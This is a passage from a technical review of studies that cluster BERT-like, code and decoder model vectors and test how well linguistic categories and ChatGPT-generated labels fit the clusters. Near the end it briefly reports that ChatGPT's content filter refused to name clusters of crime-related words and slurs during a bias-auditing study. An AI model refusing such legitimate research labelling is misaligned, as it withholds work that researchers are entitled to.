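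The rest of the gap may come from the choice of words. Dalvi and colleagues clustered mostly rare words, which Sajjad and colleagues left out. Rare words in news text include many names, and clusters of names easily match "singular proper noun". The casing rates fit this explanation, at 23% in the first study and no more than 11% for any model in the second, though here too one figure is for the last layer and the other is an average. Neither paper discusses the gap.

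### Fine and coarse tags

Many clusters that fail to match a Penn tag contain a single part of speech in several forms. For example, a cluster of 60 singular and 40 plural nouns matches neither Penn tag, even though every word in it is a noun. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the Penn tags into nine broad ones, the match rate for BERT's last layer rose from 30% to 50%. Sajjad and colleagues similarly merged tags, such as the six verb tags into one and the four noun tags into another, and their average for cased BERT rose from 13% to 42%.

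Merging tags can only raise the match rate, because a cluster that matches a fine tag also matches the coarse tag that contains it. For cased BERT, the increase comes from the 29% of clusters in which at least 90% of the words belong to one broad part of speech but no single Penn tag covers that many. Both teams take this as a sign that the models group words by part of speech without keeping to Penn's finer distinctions. Some of the increase may be due to chance, though, because a broad tag covers more words, which makes the 90% threshold easier to reach.

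Merging the 73 semantic tags into 15 groups added 8 to 10 points in each model, compared with 22 to 29 for parts of speech. The share of clusters with any label also rose less than the part-of-speech rate. According to the paper's tables, the largest rise in this share was 14 points, in cased BERT, so at least half of that model's clusters that gained a part-of-speech label already had another label. The paper's text gives a maximum of 17 points, for uncased BERT, but the tables show 13 for that model.

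### From lower to upper layers

Both papers also track the rates across layers. They plot each category relative to its own best layer, so the curves show where a category peaks but not how common it is.

In layers near the bottom of the model, many clusters consist of words that share a string of letters. One cluster in BERT's second layer, for example, contains words with "ace" in them. This happens because the method averages over word pieces, so words that share a piece start out with partly the same numbers. In BERT, clusters of words that share a suffix are most frequent somewhat later, in the lower-middle layers. Dalvi and colleagues suggest this is because a suffix like "-ful" carries grammatical information, unlike a string such as "ome".

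WordNet and LIWC also match best in the lower layers and in the embedding layer, the stored word vectors a model looks up before its first layer. Clusters there include words for family relations and for directions in space. Penn tags, semantic tags, chunk tags and CCG supertags match few clusters in the lowest layers and the most in the upper-middle layers, around layers 8 to 10. Casing follows the same pattern, presumably because its clusters are nearly all names.

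Sajjad and colleagues attribute the difference to context. In the embedding layer, all tokens of "drink" are in the same cluster. This suits WordNet's fixed labels but not the Penn tags, which differ between the noun and verb uses. In higher layers, the two uses can fall into different clusters, so more clusters match a Penn tag.

The semantic tags support this explanation. They describe meaning, as WordNet does, but the tagger assigns them in context, and they peak in the same layers as the grammatical tags. Where a label peaks seems to depend on whether it belongs to a word form or to a word in its sentence. Dalvi and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they write in their abstract that lower layers learn "shallow lexical concepts" and higher layers "semantic relations", since, judging by WordNet, groups with a common meaning are easiest to find in the lower layers.

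Context explains the high WordNet rates in the embedding layer better than it explains their fall. The noun tokens of "drink" still count as noun.food after they separate from the verb tokens. If they formed a cluster with "coffee" and "soup" in layer 12, that cluster would match WordNet as well as it would in layer 1. For the rate to fall, the upper layers must also group words less by theme and more by something else, such as grammatical form. WordNet labels chosen in context would help tell these explanations apart.

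The models differ most in their last layers. The part-of-speech and chunk rates drop sharply there in XLNet and mBERT, but most of BERT's matches remain. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the last layers adapt to the model's training task. A last-layer figure like BERT's 30% may therefore be a poor guide to other models. ALBERT's rates vary less from layer to layer, which is consistent with its layers sharing weights.

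Clusters of sentence-initial words appear almost only in BERT's last layers, a result Dalvi and colleagues call "somewhat unexpected". None form in the embedding layer, even though it contains an explicit component for position.

### Why the multilingual models score higher

The multilingual models XLM-R and mBERT have the highest totals, even though Sajjad and colleagues tested all the models on the same English news text. They attribute much of this lead to how the models split words into pieces. A multilingual model uses one set of word pieces for all its languages. Many of these pieces are short, so the model splits English words more often. mBERT splits the same text into 13% more pieces than cased BERT does. As a result, more words have pieces in common, and more clusters form around shared strings, especially in the lower layers.

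Suffixes match 25% of the clusters in XLM-R but only 1% in cased BERT. Shared strings of any kind match as many as 48% of clusters, apparently also in XLM-R. If so, only about 24 percentage points of XLM-R's 72% come from clusters that have some other label but no shared string.

The multilingual models also match more parts of speech (24% and 26%) than the rest (13% to 18%). Sajjad and colleagues speculate that a harder training task makes a model learn more about language. They point out that uncased BERT, which is trained without capital letters, matches more grammatical tags than cased BERT.

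But spelling could also raise the part-of-speech rates. Many English words ending in "-ing" are participles and many ending in "-ly" are adverbs, so a cluster of words that share an ending can match a Penn tag even if the network grouped them only by their letters. A fairer comparison would exclude clusters whose words share a string and compare the part-of-speech rates of the rest. Until someone does this, the higher totals are not good evidence that multilingual models have learned more grammar.

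### The effect of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a task can move the rates in either direction. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, clustered words before and after fine-tuning three models for sentiment analysis, that is, judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They used 600 clusters per layer and a 95% threshold, and counted only clusters with more than five word types. These are the overall rates for two of the models:

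| Model | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Chunk tag | CCG supertag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17.6% | 23.5% | 27.3% | 20.6% |
| BERT, tuned for sentiment | 11.2% | 17.0% | 21.4% | 15.1% |
| XLM-R | 20.6% | 22.6% | 22.1% | 17.9% |
| XLM-R, tuned for sentiment | 15.1% | 18.0% | 19.9% | 15.2% |

Even before fine-tuning, BERT's results differ greatly from those on news text. Chunk tags now match the most clusters and parts of speech the fewest, despite the stricter threshold. The main reason is probably that Durrani and colleagues clustered the sentiment task's own training text rather than a filtered sample of news. The ranking of the category sets is therefore not a fixed property of the model.

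Fine-tuning lowers all the rates, most of all near the output. In the final layers of the tuned BERT, fewer than 5% of clusters match a part of speech. Many clusters there consist almost entirely of words from positive sentences or almost entirely of words from negative ones. ALBERT changed even more: its rate for semantic tags fell from 27.3% to 5.3%. Its layers share their weights, so fine-tuning cannot change the upper layers without changing the lower ones. Durrani and colleagues saw the same decline in linguistic matches when they tuned the models to detect hate speech or to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

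The conclusion that linguistic knowledge "largely vanishes" from the higher layers goes further than the evidence. The distances between vectors may now mostly reflect differences between positive and negative words, but a probe might still detect smaller differences between nouns and verbs.

In ordinary BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. After Durrani and colleagues tuned the model on part-of-speech tagging, the figure rose to close to 84%.

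Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, report similar part-of-speech rates for the last layer: 87% for BERT, 83% for RoBERTa and 86% for XLM-R, with 600 clusters and a 90% threshold. They had tuned all three models for part-of-speech tagging and clustered words from that task's training data. They used tuned models to check their clustering method, as did Hawasly and colleagues, whose tuned BERT reached only 48% to 68%. Rates from tuned models do not apply to ordinary BERT, for which the comparable last-layer figure is 30%.

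### Models trained on code

Sharma and colleagues took programs from CodeNet, a large collection of code, and used a parser called Tree-sitter to give each token an exact syntactic label. They then used K-means to sort the tokens into 350 clusters for each layer of three models. At a 90% threshold, these shares of the last layer's clusters matched a syntactic label:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Tuned to label syntax | Tuned to detect compile errors | Tuned to identify the language |
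|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94% | 97% | 87% | 84% |
| UniXCoder | 27% | 98% | 71% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 78% | – | – | – |

CodeBERT's 94% is about three times the part-of-speech rate for BERT's last layer. The code labels are exact, but that can't explain much of the difference, since the English taggers are right about 95% to 97% of the time. The kind of label probably matters more. A bracket or a keyword has the same label almost everywhere, and most names that a programmer invents are labelled "identifier". CodeBERT's 328 matching clusters share 36 labels, and DeepSeek's 274 share 20. Labels this broad are more like coarse parts of speech than like the full Penn tagset. Sharma and colleagues describe a cluster of variable names ending in 1, such as "tab1", "sum1" and "ans1". It would match "identifier", but that label doesn't capture the shared ending.

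UniXCoder is the exception, with only 96 matching clusters and five distinct labels. Sharma and colleagues found that syntactic matches become less common towards the output in all three models, but drop more steeply in UniXCoder, so its last layer does not represent the rest of the model well.

Tuning for compile errors or language identification modestly reduces the rate of syntactic matches in CodeBERT but more than doubles it in UniXCoder, so the paper's general claim of a modest decline doesn't hold for UniXCoder. Training on a task with no syntactic labels therefore doesn't always reduce syntactic grouping, and may increase it in a model whose last layer had little to begin with.

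### Decoder models

Nearly all the results for English come from models like BERT, in which each word's vector can depend on the whole sentence. Most current chatbots use decoders, which process text from left to right to predict the next token, so a word's vector depends only on that word and what came before it. For example, a decoder gives "light" the same vector in "The light went out" as in "The light suitcase fell", although it is a noun in the first sentence and an adjective in the second, so no clustering algorithm could separate the two uses. The rates for BERT may therefore be a poor guide to decoders.

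Few rates are available for decoders. Hawasly and colleagues found a part-of-speech rate of 27.5% in Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. The rate of 78% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a decoder from 2024, is for code. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate on ordinary text for a decoder released in 2025 or 2026.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), the closest recent work, compares K-means clusters of word embeddings with categories defined by people, but it doesn't count how many clusters match a linguistic category. The models tested include several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. One of the paper's measures, the adjusted Rand index, is based on how many pairs of items are together in both groupings or apart in both. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The models score significantly above chance on this and two related measures.

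These scores cannot be converted into match rates. If a model divided birds into two clusters, each containing only birds, both would match the category "bird", but the Rand index would count every pair of birds split between them as a disagreement. Bondielli and colleagues don't provide a match rate for Llama 3 8B either, because they study latents instead of token clusters.

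## Where do the categories fail to fit what the network has grouped?

In the seven models that Sajjad and colleagues compared, 28% to 56% of the clusters match no linguistic category. Even a label that passes the 90% threshold can fail to describe what the words in a cluster have in common. Judging how well the labels fit requires reading the clusters, which Dalvi and colleagues did for BERT's last layer.

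### Reading the clusters by hand

The three annotators read the sample of 279 clusters and labelled each one they found meaningful, either from a shared list or with their own labels. The list started empty and grew from round to round, so the annotators could name things that no existing resource covers.

The annotators found 87% of the clusters meaningful. Given the sample size, the true share for the whole layer is probably between 83% and 91%. This is far above the 47% of clusters that Sajjad and colleagues matched to some category in the same model. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two studies clustered different words and the 47% is an average over all layers. Human judgment is also a looser test than a 90% threshold. The annotation study had no random groups of words as a control, so nobody knows how many of those the annotators would have called meaningful.

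Dalvi and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement as substantial, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.64. But these figures compare the annotators with the final, consolidated answer, not with each other, according to a table in the paper's appendix. The final answer depends partly on each annotator's own, which inflates the agreement.

The three annotators may have agreed with each other much less than with the final answer. On whether a cluster is meaningful, each annotator agreed with the final answer for about 92% of the clusters, while chance would give roughly 78% because most answers were "yes". If the final answer was always that of the majority, then at most one annotator dissented on any cluster, and two annotators agreed with each other about 83% of the time, for a kappa of only about 0.25. The true figure is higher if the three sometimes changed their minds together after discussion.

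Only one of the 174 labels (183 according to the appendix), "first word of a sentence", is syntactic. This is weak evidence that BERT's last layer groups words almost entirely by meaning, because the annotators had instructions to look for meaning first and syntax second, and the sample contained no function words. The count also depends on how finely the labels divide each area. Cricket, baseball, rugby and ice hockey each have their own label, while the one syntactic label applies to ten of the clusters in the published list.

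Other researchers define syntax more broadly. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) gives a language model up to 20 words from a cluster, with a few contexts, and asks it to classify the cluster as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. Its instructions count word form, punctuation and position in the sentence as syntactic. By that definition, the 11 lexical and 10 morphological labels would also be syntactic, bringing the number of syntactic labels to 22.

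### From 279 clusters to a million tokens

To get a larger dataset, Dalvi and colleagues assigned new tokens to the labelled clusters automatically. They first assigned each token to the cluster with the nearest mean, but this was inaccurate because the clusters have irregular shapes. They then trained a classifier to predict a token's cluster from its contextual vector, which reached a precision of 75% on held-out data. The paper describes the held-out data as 10% of the clusters, but it must mean 10% of the tokens, since a classifier cannot predict a cluster that is absent from its training data.

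The team ran the classifier on two million more news sentences and kept only predictions with a confidence above 97%. This produced BERT ConceptNet, a dataset of about a million labelled tokens. Two million sentences of this kind contain about 40 million tokens, so only 2% or 3% of them received a label.

The high threshold should remove many errors, but Dalvi and colleagues don't report the precision of the predictions that passed it. The classifier can also assign tokens only to the clusters that the annotators labelled. A token that belongs in one of the other 700 or so clusters should get no label, but this happens only if the classifier's confidence is below the threshold. The dataset is therefore more useful as a collection of examples than as a reference for what BERT's clusters contain.

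Even labels that people create specifically for a network's clusters can be broader than the groups they describe. QCRI, the institute where most of the team worked, presents the dataset as a complement to existing linguistic categories, but one of the two samples on its web page is a group of birds labelled "land animal". The paper reports that BERT separates land, sea and flying animals, but the label list has entries only for land and sea. Four other clusters all have the label "adverb ending in -ly", which doesn't show how they differ.

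### Labels that are too broad

Among the automatic labels, the Penn tag for cardinal numbers is the clearest example of a poor fit. The cluster of percentages and the cluster of sums of money both match it, so both count as successes in the match rate. The annotators' list has many more kinds of number: years in the 18th and 19th centuries, whole numbers, numbers from 100 to 500, and scores in cricket, baseball and American football. Most of these would also get the cardinal number tag.

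Dalvi and colleagues call the split between percentages and money semantic. But the annotators noted that the numbers in the money cluster come after a currency symbol or before a word ending in "-illion". BERT learns to predict missing words from the words around them, so it could have separated "9.6 percent" from "9.6 billion" by the neighbouring word alone. The clusters are consistent with both this explanation and the semantic one.

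The semantic tag set has only one tag for persons, but BERT groups names more finely. It has separate clusters for baseball players, soccer players and other athletes, and for surnames from different parts of the world.

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* describes a cluster containing the function names "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow", which a language model labelled "mathematical operations". A parser would normally label each of them an identifier, but that label also fits thousands of names unrelated to mathematics. More accurate tagging would not help, because "identifier" is already correct. The matching rule cannot detect this kind of misfit because it measures purity, not coverage.

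### Labels that name a side effect

A label can also describe every word in a cluster without being the reason the model grouped them. The casing labels are the best example, since nearly all the clusters that match them consist of names. Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the models group these words by meaning, and that the words share capital letters because they are names.

Sajjad and colleagues report a casing rate of at least 7%, apparently for uncased BERT too. If the figure does include uncased BERT, a model can produce "casing" clusters without ever seeing a capital letter, and the label there must be a side effect of some other grouping.

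For other labels, the data don't show whether the category matches what the network has grouped. One cluster in BERT's last layer consists of superlatives, such as those ending in "-est". BERT may have grouped them by grammar or by spelling. One could check by looking for words that have only one of the two properties. If the cluster included "worst" but not "forest", grammar would be the better explanation. One could test the many clusters of "-ly" adverbs in the same way, using "often" and "family".

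### Tags that are too fine, and clusters that cross them

Many clusters match a part of speech only after researchers merge the Penn tags. Sajjad and colleagues show a cluster that mixes past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs and gerunds, which all fall under the merged verb tag.

Merging categories may produce a label too broad to be informative. Dalvi and colleagues show an unmatched cluster of singular and plural nouns, many of which WordNet lists under food or plants. Merging the two Penn tags gives "noun", which would pass the threshold but leave out this shared meaning. The annotators' list includes a much more informative label, "food and plant". The verbs in the other cluster also have similar meanings, which the label "verb" doesn't capture.

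A cluster can fail to match even when a suitable category exists. Sajjad and colleagues show an unmatched cluster of verbs for cognitive processes, in various forms. WordNet has a category for such verbs, verb.cognition, and other clusters match it. Since this cluster doesn't, fewer than 90% of its words must be listed there, perhaps because the researchers' idea of a cognitive process is wider than WordNet's.

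Merging tags helps less when a cluster crosses the main divisions of a tagset. In one case, BERT groups countries with the adjectives derived from them, such as "France" with "French". The merged Penn tags still separate nouns from adjectives. The semantic tagset has one tag for places such as "Japan" and another for origins such as "French", both within the wider group of named entities. The label for that wider group would fit the cluster, but it would also fit a cluster of companies. Neither tagset has a category for only places and their adjectives.

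### Several properties at once

In other clusters, several labels fit at once. The annotators labelled one cluster, made up of words like "20-year-old", as hyphenated, as adjectives, as ending in "-year-old" and as describing age. Nearly any word with that ending also has the other three properties, so these are hardly four separate findings. Counting labels cannot show which property, if any, the model uses.

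In other cases, a cluster needs more than one label, and each label narrows the group further. The published list has some clusters labelled just "first word of a sentence", others for names of people, and others for names of people at the start of a sentence. One cluster of this last kind contains only East Asian names. It needs both "first word" and "person", since neither label alone would separate it from the rest. Matching it with "proper noun" would be correct but would miss two of its three properties.

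Dalvi and colleagues mention both kinds of cluster as evidence that BERT's groups have many facets. Only the second kind supports this, because the properties vary independently only in that kind.

### Groups without a name

Some clusters match no category in the lists, but a person can easily name them. Dalvi and colleagues show one made up of compound words, which none of the category sets has a label for. Many of the 152 semantic labels also name groups that the lists lack, such as wine, social media, removable storage devices and characters from *Game of Thrones*. Adding categories to the lists would fill these gaps.

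The annotators saw no meaningful relation between the words in the remaining 36 clusters, or 13%, of the hand-labelled sample. The paper and its conference poster, *Discovering Latent Concepts in BERT*, call such clusters uninterpretable. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned a relation that people cannot understand.

A simpler explanation is that some clusters are leftovers. The algorithm must put every token into one of exactly 1,000 clusters, so tokens that fit nowhere well may end up together. Repeating the clustering with other sentences or a different number of clusters could test this, because words with a real relation should group together again and leftovers should scatter. Neither 2022 paper reports such a test for individual clusters. Some of the 36 may also have an ordinary explanation that the annotators missed, which is one reason to ask a language model for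 suggestions.

### Gender and origin behind neutral labels

A broad label can also conceal a social association. In BERT's last layer, Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster that contains "Moms", "Mothers", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". The annotators' labels for it included "feminine". The semantic tag for roles would fit most of the words, but that tag alone would not show the connection with gender.

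The cluster even includes a token of "housekeeping" that means careful administration, from a headline that praises the staff of a welfare office and mentions no woman or household. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned from its training data to associate such work with women.

That is plausible, but the words also all relate to family or the home. It would help to know which clusters contain "butler", "dad" and "uncle". If they are in the same cluster as these words, the cluster is about the household. If they are in another one, gender is the more likely reason for the grouping. Comparing "housekeeper" with job titles outside the home would also help.

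BERT divides people's names by region or religion, while the Penn tags label them as proper nouns and the semantic tags as persons. For example, "Musa" appears in a list of booked footballers, "Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev". The list doesn't indicate where he comes from, yet BERT's vector for the name falls in a cluster of names from the Arab world. He is probably Ahmed Musa, a Nigerian who played for the same Russian club as the other three, in which case the cluster reflects where the name is common rather than where he comes from.

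The annotators labelled one cluster "Muslim names", although a name does not establish anyone's religion. The label describes what the annotators associate with the names, but the model may have grouped them by region, spelling or the kind of news story they appear in.

Dalvi and colleagues warn that a system for approving loans, for instance, should not rely on an applicant's background as inferred from their name. The clusters show that the vectors contain this information, which is a reason to test such a system for bias, but they don't show that it affects any decision.

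### Do combined categories help?

Sajjad and colleagues suggest that combinations of categories can explain many unmatched clusters. To test this, they counted how many Penn tags are needed to cover at least 90% of a cluster's words, and they conclude that three tags can explain "a majority of the clusters". The table shows their figures as shares of all clusters. The sums and the "one to three" column are new calculations, and the last column repeats the overall match rates.

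| Model | One tag | Two | Three | Four to six | One to three | Sum | Match any category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 13% | 11% | 14% | 9% | 38% | 47% | 47.2% |
| BERT, uncased | 16% | 12% | 13% | 7% | 41% | 48% | 50.4% |
| RoBERTa | 18% | 13% | 11% | 8% | 42% | 50% | 50.1% |
| ALBERT | 17% | 13% | 15% | 7% | 45% | 52% | 51.6% |
| XLNet | 17% | 12% | 9% | 4% | 38% | 42% | 43.6% |
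| mBERT | 26% | 20% | 14% | 5% | 60% | 65% | 66.0% |
| XLM-R | 24% | 23% | 18% | 5% | 65% | 70% | 72.4% |

The figures for one, two and three tags must refer to different clusters. XLNet's figure for three tags is lower than its figure for two, which would be impossible if the three-tag figure included clusters that need only one or two. The three figures add up to more than half in the two multilingual models, but only 38% to 45% in the other five.

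Sajjad and colleagues probably counted only clusters that already had a match of some kind, such as a WordNet label or a shared suffix. The last two columns show that, in all seven models, the sum is within 2.4 points of the share of clusters that match at least one category of any kind. The remaining clusters are also unlikely to need seven or more tags. In cased BERT, only 2% of clusters need five tags and 1% need six, so it would be very strange if 53% needed seven or more.

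On that reading, "a majority" is correct for the matched clusters, since 81% to 93% of them need at most three Penn tags. But the figures then don't cover the unmatched clusters, which were the reason for combining categories.

The merged tags provide better evidence. They label about 27% of the previously unlabelled clusters in cased BERT, and across the seven models this figure ranges from 21% in XLNet to 34% in mBERT. However, some of the new labels will be as uninformative as "noun".

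Free combinations of tags are also more likely than merged tags to fit a cluster by chance. The Penn tagset has 48 tags, which form 1,128 pairs and 17,296 sets of three. With enough tags, a combined label can cover any cluster, even a random one. Such a label is convincing only if it fits real clusters better than random groups of the same size.

Another problem is that counting tags in this way joins them with "or", so each added tag makes the label broader. This suits a cluster with several verb forms. For countries and their adjectives, Sajjad and colleagues propose "a mix of geopolitical entities and adjectives", which would also describe a cluster with "France", "Japan", "green" and "slow". A good label would have to join some properties with "and", because each word in the cluster either names a place or is an adjective and refers to a place. Clusters whose label is already too broad,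 such as sums of money, need "and" as well. The table has no tests of such combinations.

### Letting a classifier invent the categories

In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) looked for a model's own categories in a different way. They trained a classifier to answer a yes/no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, without telling it the types of entity. The classifier answers by sorting phrases into up to 32 unnamed classes, which the researchers then compared with the types linguists use.

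For each phrase, the classifier calculates 32 scores, s₁ to s₃₂, one for each class. The probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = S / (1 + S), where S = e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s₃₂.

One high score is enough for a "yes". If one class scores 2 and the rest score very low, S is about 7.4 and the probability is about 88%. The class with the highest score becomes the phrase's category. Nothing in the training data marks people and dates as different classes, so if they end up in different ones, their vectors must be easy to separate.

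Without added penalties, the classifier may put nearly every phrase into one class, so Michael and colleagues added two, one for using too few classes overall and one for splitting a single phrase's probability among several classes. With both penalties, the classifier for named entities in BERT-large (a version of BERT with 24 layers) spread phrases over the equivalent of seven equally large classes, up from about three, but its accuracy on the yes/no question dropped from 96% to 88%.

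They measured the fit with two scores. For each phrase, precision is the share of its class that has the same human label, and recall is the share of all phrases with that label that are in the same class. These correspond to purity and coverage, so the scores penalise both mixed classes and split categories. F1 combines the two and is 1 for a perfect fit. These are the F1 scores for some types of entity in BERT-large and in ELMo, a slightly older language model:

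| Entity type | BERT-large | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo and BERT both score 0.50 overall, compared with 0.23 for putting all entities into a single class and 0.26 for BERT's stored word vectors, which ignore context. Both models' contextual vectors therefore separate some familiar categories clearly, but their strengths differ. ELMo has a distinct class for people, whereas BERT tends to group people with places and nationalities. The very low scores are for entity types that require more knowledge of the world to recognise.

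The classes and the human labels divide numbers differently. The labels separate cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"). Both models group small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and keep larger cardinals separate. Michael and colleagues interpret this as a distinction between small and large numbers. It could also reflect spelling, since newspapers tend to write small numbers and ordinals as words and larger numbers as digits.

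Michael and colleagues also tried the method on semantic roles, the parts that phrases play in relation to a verb, such as the person acting or the thing affected. BERT-large's classes divide these roles more finely than the human labels do, with the equivalent of about 19 equally large classes against 9. The most common label for the person or thing acting has a recall of only 0.17, so its phrases are spread over many classes. They point out that the labels come from PropBank, a corpus that defines its main roles separately for each verb, so one label covers rather different roles. But the precision is only 0.52, so the classes are also quite mixed and not simply finer versions of the label.

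This method finds some of the same misfits as clustering, such as different kinds of number under one label and people grouped with places. It is more targeted because the yes/no question directs it towards entities or roles, rather than whatever most affects the distances between vectors. For the same reason, the classes depend partly on the question and the classifier. Michael and colleagues let the classifier combine all layers of the model, so its classes are not clusters in any one layer. They ran it five times for each task and found the same main patterns each time. They caution that the method can miss existing structure, so a low score for "law" does not show that BERT cannot distinguish laws from other entities.

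### Why no single set of groups can fit

Clustering puts each token into exactly one group. But a word in a sentence has many properties, such as tense or number, topic and grammatical role. If its vector reflects several of these, one set of groups cannot match them all.

Suppose a layer with only two neurons processes the words "walked", "walks", "believed" and "believes". The first neuron's activation is 0 for the past tense and 1 for the present. The second's is 0 for verbs of movement and 2 for verbs of thinking. The four vectors are then (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2).

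The squared distance between "walked" and "walks" is 1, and between "walked" and "believed" 4. With two clusters, the algorithm groups the words by topic. Each cluster is then half past and half present, so neither matches a Penn tag, and the tags look too fine. With four clusters, each word has its own cluster and matches its Penn tag, but each tense is split across two clusters, so the tags look too broad. No number of clusters produces exactly one per tense, even though a probe could read the tense perfectly from the first neuron.

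Real vectors reflect many more properties. Ten independent yes/no properties allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, more than the 1,000 clusters of the 2022 studies. Not every combination occurs (nouns have no tense, for example), and some properties hardly affect the vector. But with so many properties, the clusters will follow those that move the vectors furthest apart, and other categories will fit badly.

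Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, give a theoretical reason to expect such mixtures. They imagine that hidden attributes z₁, z₂, …, z_ℓ, such as tense, plurality, sentiment and topic, determine how a text begins and which word comes next. Under certain conditions, a model that has learned to predict the next word from the preceding text *x* represents that text by a vector of the form

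f(x) ≈ A · [ log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …, log p(z_ℓ | x) ] + b.

Here p(zᵢ | x) is the probabilities of an attribute's possible values, given the text. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all texts, so each number in a text's vector is a weighted sum that can involve every attribute. Subtracting one text's vector from another cancels b and leaves a sum of contributions from all the attributes on which the two texts differ. The squared distance used for clustering combines these contributions into a single number, and each attribute's contribution can't be recovered from it.

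The result depends on strong conditions. The text must almost completely determine the attributes, and the attributes' probabilities must vary little from one possible next word to another. The result also applies only to the vector from which a model predicts the next word, not to every layer, and BERT instead learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT provides more direct evidence of mixed properties in its clusters of East Asian names at the start of a sentence, which reflect position, type of name and origin at once.

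If vectors are mixtures, a category can fit badly even though the model represents it well. One remedy is to let a token belong to several groups, as sparse autoencoders do. But this argument applies only to clusters that mix recognisable properties. It gives no reason to think that the 13% of clusters nobody could name have a hidden meaning.

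## Can a language model name the clusters better than a fixed category list?

Free-text labelling avoids the limits of a fixed list without the slow work of labelling by hand. Researchers give a language model the words in a cluster, sometimes with the sentences they come from, and prompt it for a short name. The name can be one that no tagset contains, such as "ice hockey terms" or "Scandinavian place names". But the model can produce a plausible name for almost any list of words, so someone has to check the names.

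Feldhus and Kopf describe a general shift from testing for concepts on a fixed list to what they call open-vocabulary descriptions. Most of the work they survey describes neurons and latents rather than clusters, but the difficulties are similar. They warn that the same evidence can get a different description if the prompt or the describing model changes, and that descriptions are often too broad.

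### ChatGPT as an annotator

In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) ran the first large test on clusters of contextual vectors. They prepared the news text as Sajjad and colleagues had and used Ward's method to form 600 clusters per layer. They gave ChatGPT the words of each cluster, without any sentences, and the instruction "Give a short and concise label that best describes the following list of words".

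They named 39,000 clusters from BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ALBERT and XLM-R this way, and published them as a dataset called Transformers Concept-Net. The total is consistent with 600 clusters per layer in five models, each with twelve layers plus an embedding layer.

To check the names, they used 269 of the clusters from BERT's last layer that Dalvi and colleagues had labelled by hand. Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with example sentences and the name ChatGPT gave it, and answered three questions. The table shows the majority answers.

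| Question | Majority verdict | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the name acceptable? | yes 244, no 25 | 0.71 |
| If so, is it precise? | yes 181, no 60 | 0.34 |
| How does it compare with the human label? | better 82, equal 121, worse 58, no majority 8 | 0.56 |

Of ChatGPT's names, 90.7% were acceptable, and 75.1% of those were precise. Overall, it gave a precise name to 181 of the 269 clusters, or 67%. That figure is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about what counts as precise (kappa = 0.34).

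ChatGPT's name was at least as good as the human label in 75.5% of cases, but most of these were ties. It was better in 30% of cases and worse in 22%. Excluding ties, its name was better in 82 of 140 comparisons, and 140 coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty.

The comparison was probably not blind either. The human labels are codes such as "SEM:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", while ChatGPT writes phrases such as "Terms related to ice hockey", so annotators could easily tell which was which. Some annotators may have preferred ChatGPT's labels only because they read better.

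### Meaning before form

Mousi and colleagues also compared the kinds of label that people and ChatGPT gave to the same clusters:

| Type of label | Human annotators | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 68.4% | 85.5% |
| Lexical | 16.7% | 1.1% |
| Morphological | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Syntactic | 2.2% | no figure |
| Uninterpretable | 9.7% | 3.3% |

The human column adds up to 100%, but ChatGPT's adds up to 92.9%, which leaves about 19 clusters unaccounted for. The largest difference is in lexical labels, which describe properties such as hyphens or capital letters. People gave these labels to about 45 clusters, and ChatGPT gave them to about three.

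In some of these cases, ChatGPT's name is more informative. It named two clusters "Football scores" and "US political party affiliations by state and district", while the annotators had labelled both "hyphenated". Newspapers write both kinds of words with hyphens, so the hyphen is probably a side effect, as capital letters are for names.

In other clusters, the words have no particular meaning in common. One cluster consists of verbs in the third person singular of the present tense, and ChatGPT called it "Actions/Events in News Articles". Since all the text in the sample is news, this label would also fit most other verbs. The Penn tagset has a tag for exactly this verb form, and the matching rule could have found it by counting. The annotators preferred the human label for 58 clusters, and in eight of these the words share a spelling pattern, a word form or a position in the sentence.

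Better knowledge of language would not have prevented all of ChatGPT's labelling errors. It called some clusters of words that came first in their sentences "Sports Terminology", "Numerical data" and "Verbs describing actions and states". Nobody can tell the words' position from a bare list, except perhaps by guessing from the capital letters.

Adding sentences to the prompt helps with some of these clusters. ChatGPT called a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data" when it had only the numbers, and "Cricket Scores" when it also had ten sentences. Mousi and colleagues set aside the eight clusters above and ten that ChatGPT had not named. They report that adding sentences improved 11 of the remaining 40 names, though their appendix says 9 of 38. Sentences did not help with a cluster that the annotators had recognised as American rock bands and artists. They left sentences out of the main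 prompt to save money, so the names in the dataset probably have the same weakness.

The ten clusters without a name had triggered ChatGPT's content filter. One of them contained words about crime and assault. The filter also blocked racial slurs in a model trained to detect hate speech. A researcher auditing a model for bias needs names for clusters like these, and would have to generate them with a model that has no such filter.

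### Free text can be as coarse as a tagset

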